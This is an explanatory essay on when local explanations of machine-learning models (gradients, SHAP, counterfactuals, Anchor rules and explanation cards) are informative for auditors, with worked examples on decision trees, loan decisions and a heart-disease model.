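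$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the label of input $x_i$. For example, take two inputs and functions with outputs between −1 and 1. If the set contains every such function, one of them always matches both labels, so the complexity is 1. If it contains only constants, the best one matches perfectly when the labels are the same, which happens half the time, and scores 0 when they differ. The complexity is then ½. A single function can't adapt to the labels, so its agreement averages out to 0.

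An explanation is informative if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ has a lower complexity than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Any reduction counts, however small.

### Gradients

If the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, its gradient is uninformative. To see why, draw some random inputs with labels and take a function that has the known output at $x_0$ and matches the labels as well as possible. None of the random inputs lands exactly on $x_0$, so there is a gap around it, in which we can bend the function without affecting how well it matches the labels. With one feature, let $t$ be the distance from $x_0$ and $r$ the radius of the gap. Adding

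$$s\,t\,\Big(1 - \frac{t^2}{r^2}\Big)^2 \qquad \text{for } |t| < r$$

raises the slope at $x_0$ by $s$ but moves the output by less than $0.29\,s\,r$. With $s = 100$ and $r = 0.0001$, that is less than 0.003. Whatever gradient the auditor sees, the models that share it can match random labels as well as all the others.

Such a bend requires an abrupt change in slope, so limits on slope and curvature rule it out. Suppose the output at $x_0$ is 0, the slope stays between −1 and 1, and it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. At a distance of 0.1, the output could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. If the auditor learns that the gradient at $x_0$ is 1, she knows the output there is between 0.09 and 0.1. The remaining models match a label of −1 at that point less closely than some of the models ruled out. Some of the random inputs will fall near $x_0$, so the average agreement drops and the gradient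 is informative.

A limit on the slope alone isn't enough, because the function could still bend sharply very close to $x_0$. Being almost a straight line overall isn't enough either. For example, $f(x) = 3x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ stays within 0.001 of the line $3x$, but its gradient ranges from −7 to 13. If we raised $x$ by 0.1 and ran the model again, the output would rise by about 0.3 from any starting point.

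Günther and colleagues expect many of these results to hold for smoothed gradients too, if the smoothing covers only a small neighbourhood. Integrated Gradients may behave differently because its path crosses more of the input space.

### SHAP and decision trees

SHAP averages outputs over much of the data, so changing the function near $x_0$ is not enough to keep the SHAP scores the same. Günther and colleagues study SHAP for decision trees. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 50, to an endpoint called a leaf, which has a fixed output.

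If the tree can be arbitrarily deep, SHAP is uninformative as well. The SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. When every feature is continuous, a random input almost certainly shares none. A deep tree can therefore give each random input a tiny leaf that outputs the required label. If the leaves are small enough, they avoid all inputs that share a value with $x_0$, and the rest of the tree can offset their effect on the average. The SHAP values therefore stay the same whatever labels the tree matches. The same construction works for an additive model made of one deep tree per feature, even though the SHAP values correctly give each tree's contribution at $x_0$.

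The proof doesn't cover columns such as sex or number of bathrooms, where different rows often share a value. SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid, but the information may be slight. With ten features, the SHAP values give ten equations for 1,023 unknown averages, one for each choice of which features to fix while averaging over the rest.

Redundant columns cause another problem for SHAP because it combines values from different people. If a table lists height in both centimetres and inches, the scores partly depend on the model's output for an impossible person who is 180 centimetres and 60 inches tall. A developer could change that output, and therefore the scores, without changing the output for any real person. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative in a simple example with two features that are always equal.

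Shallow trees don't have enough leaves to hide their behaviour in this way. Take a tree that asks a single question about one feature. The feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outputs lie between −1 and 1. At the input 0.1, the output is 0 and the SHAP value is −0.3, so by completeness the average output is 0.3. The tree returns 0 on the input's side of some split point $c$ and another value $v$ on the other side. If $c$ were below 0.1, fewer than a tenth of inputs would get the output $v$, which is too few to produce an average of 0.3. So $c$ is above 0.1, and

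$$(1 - c)\,v = 0.3$$

Since $v$ is at most 1, $c$ is at most 0.7, and since $c$ is above 0.1, $v$ is more than ⅓. The auditor can conclude that raising the feature to 0.8 would raise the output by more than ⅓.

This conclusion fails if the tree can have a second level of questions. The output could then be 1 between 0.3 and 0.6 and 0 everywhere else. Its average is still 0.3, but raising the feature to 0.8 would not change the output. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for trees of any fixed depth, so an explanation can be informative in their sense without answering the auditor's question.

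### What "uninformative" means

Günther and colleagues conclude that one can't deduce any tangible information from current local explanations unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable. They therefore doubt that such explanations are suitable under the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Two of their results suggest their conclusion is too strong.

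One theorem concerns counterfactual explanations, which present an edited input that the model classifies differently. Without further guarantees, such an explanation only shows the model's output on one more input. Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function or any deep tree. An engineer who pastes a tag onto an X-ray and sees the diagnosis change knows exactly how the model responds to that edit, but the result is uninformative by their definition because it guarantees nothing about other X-rays.

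The other result is about Anchor's rules, such as "the model approves applicants who earn over $40,000 and owe less than $5,000". A rule's precision is the share of the applicants it covers whose output it predicts correctly. For deep trees, even a rule with 99 per cent precision is uninformative, because Rademacher complexity allows one to choose the tree after seeing the random applicants, so the exceptions can always fall where they are needed. A rule with 100 per cent precision has no exceptions and is informative whatever the model is.

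"Uninformative" is therefore closer in meaning to "guarantees nothing about other inputs" than to "useless". The lack of a guarantee is still a serious limitation for an auditor who wants to know how a model will behave on future patients.

A rule without exceptions is informative because it makes a claim about a whole region. An attribution can do the same if it comes with a guarantee that it barely changes nearby. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if, for all inputs $x$ and $y$ within a distance $r$ of $x_0$,

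$$\lVert E(f, x) - E(f, y)\rVert \le \delta\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

For gradients, the guarantee is a limit on how sharply the model curves within the region. With this guarantee, a gradient is informative for any differentiable model whose slope has a known limit. But only someone who can analyse the model can provide the guarantee, because a finite number of test inputs could miss a sharp bend between them.

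### Comparison with the worst-case test

Attributions fail the worst-case test of Bilodeau and colleagues if any two models that behave differently have the same scores. SHAP therefore fails this test for decision trees with two levels of questions when the auditor asks whether raising the feature from 0.1 to 0.8 changes the output. SHAP is still informative for these trees under the definition of Günther and colleagues, which requires only that the scores narrow down the possible models. That definition doesn't specify what an auditor learns from the scores or how she could extract it.

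An uninformative explanation can also answer a particular question perfectly. Even if the model could be any differentiable function, a nonzero gradient at $x_0$ shows whether the output is rising or falling there, though not how far from $x_0$ this continues.

The two sets of proofs apply different standards but use the same method. They change the model in a place that doesn't affect the explanation, or offset the change somewhere else. This is much harder with a simple or smooth model, because its behaviour in one place restricts its behaviour in others.

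How smooth a model must be for attributions to be useful in practice is an open question. Günther and colleagues don't yet have a way to measure how much information a gradient carries under a given limit on curvature. They cite work showing that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature, so a developer who wants usable gradients may not have to give up much accuracy.

### Stable scores, neighbourhoods and redundant features

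*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that in general no single attribution method can be both robust and sensitive to recourse. A method is robust if a small change in the input never causes a large change in the scores, and sensitive to recourse if the scores point people to a limited change that would get them a better decision.

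Suppose a bank approves small loans and large, secured ones, but nothing in between. Let $t$ be the requested amount relative to a medium-sized loan. The bank's model approves when $t^2 \ge 1$, and applicants can change $t$ by up to 1.05. An applicant at $t = -0.1$ can get only a smaller loan, so a useful score must be negative there, while an applicant at $t = 0.1$ can get only a larger one, so the score must be positive. If the score changes gradually, it must be 0 somewhere in between, where it gives an applicant no direction for changing her request even though she could get a loan.

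Gradient equals $2t$ here and behaves exactly like this. At $t = 0$ it correctly shows that a tiny change would do almost nothing, but the applicant needs to know the effect of a change of 1. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. One of their workarounds is to return a set of attributions, which could show this applicant both directions.

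*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) studies the size of the change. It shows that eight methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP, Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the error. The paper also proves that no single method can be optimal in every neighbourhood.

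The wavy line $3x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$, for example, has a gradient of 13 at $x = 0$, which correctly predicts the effect of raising $x$ by 0.00001. For a step of 0.1, the gradient predicts a rise of 1.3, but the actual rise is about 0.3. A slope of 3 would be right for this larger step but not for the smaller one. To predict the effect of a particular change, one should therefore choose a method whose neighbourhood is about the size of that change.

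A different limit applies when several models are equally accurate. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the data, as two tags would be if a hospital printed both on every X-ray. One training run might produce the model $2a$ and another the model $2b$. The two models make identical predictions on the data, but an accurate attribution gives all the credit to $a$ in the first and to $b$ in the second. No fixed ranking of the two features can be right about both models unless it allows ties.

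Attributions can still predict what a given model will do. For the model $2a$, a slope of 2 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ is correct. An auditor can go wrong by applying the ranking to a retrained model or taking it as a fact about the data. Averaging the two models' attributions gives each feature a slope of 1, which is stable but wrong for both models, because raising $b$ alone by one unit changes the output by 0 in one and by 2 in the other.

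### An explanation card for a heart patient

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) proposes that whoever supplies an explanation should also state where it holds and what readers may conclude from it. In its main example for SHAP, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. Her patient is 43, and the SHAP value for his age is −0.22. She also has a plot of SHAP values against age for many patients, in which the values rise to about zero at age 53. She might naturally conclude that similar patients have similar scores, and that the model would give her patient a higher risk if he were older.

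Either conclusion can be wrong, as Günther and colleagues show with three models trained on public heart disease data. Each combines many decision trees:

- **100 trees of unlimited depth:** one patient's nearest neighbours had both positive and negative scores for age, even when they were about as old as he was.
- **100 trees of depth 3:** another patient's neighbours had scores that rose with age. But when the researchers raised only his age, his predicted risk fell. The scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also depend on age, and a plot of the scores for age doesn't show that.
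- **300 trees of depth 1:** each tree asks about a single feature, so the model is additive. The plot matched the actual change in the prediction exactly.

The card warns the doctor when the plot is misleading. To make one, the provider does the following:

1. Find the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and state the range of each feature among them. The sample card covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, along with limits on cholesterol, heart rate and other measurements.
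2. For each feature, plot these patients' SHAP values and fit a curve through them.
3. Take each patient in turn, vary the feature across its range while keeping the others fixed, and run the model each time. Shift the resulting curve so that it passes through that patient's SHAP value: $$c_i(a) = f(a, \text{other features of } x_i) - f(x_i) + \phi_j(x_i)$$
4. Draw dotted lines along the highest and lowest of these curves.

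If the dotted lines on the card are close together, the fitted curve roughly reflects how age affects the prediction. If a patient's SHAP value for age is −0.2 and the lines at age 53 are at −0.1 and 0.1, changing his age to 53 would raise the model's score by between 0.1 and 0.3. If the lines were at −0.6 and 0.5, the change could be anything from −0.4 to 0.7, so the doctor wouldn't know whether the score would rise or fall.

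The model with trees of depth 3 produced both the successful sample card and the misleading plot. Its scores may therefore predict the effect of a change for some patients but not others, and a general statement about the model would not reveal this variation.

Günther and colleagues support the card with two theorems. Under the first, SHAP values become informative if they are stable enough within a region, because completeness prevents the output from varying by more than the combined variation of the scores. But the requirement is weak. If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the patient's output is 0.7, a combined variation of 0.6 is small enough, although it shows only that similar patients have outputs above about 0.1. The second theorem concerns the variance of each feature's score among patients with the same value for that feature. If this variance is at most $\varepsilon$ on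 average for each of $d$ features, an additive model fits the region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound is 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1.

The dotted lines are less of a guarantee than the paper suggests. They bound the change for the patients whose curves the provider computed, but the change for another patient within the stated ranges could fall outside the lines. A provider can give a stronger guarantee for a single decision tree, because each leaf covers an exact range of values. In the paper's card for a rejected loan applicant, the advice is to save 100 Deutsche Marks. This advice remains valid as long as her savings stay above that amount and she doesn't open a checking account. The card also includes a warning that changes to other features may alter the decision.

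The card's information about how age would affect the prediction comes from step 3, which tests the model directly on edited inputs. The patient's individual curve would show the doctor exactly how age affects his prediction, without SHAP or the 50 neighbours. SHAP adds a breakdown of how his prediction differs from the average, and the card shows whether she can also read that breakdown as the effect of changing a feature.

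There is no direct evidence yet that the cards help readers, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. They cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues in which people found counterfactual explanations easier to understand when they covered a region instead of a single point. That is encouraging for the loan card, but a SHAP card is much more demanding to read, with dots, a fitted curve and two dotted lines for every feature. In the apartment experiments, even eight accurate weights made people's predictions worse. A useful study would give some doctors the card and others the ordinary SHAP plot, then ask both groups about patients like the one whose predicted risk fell with age.
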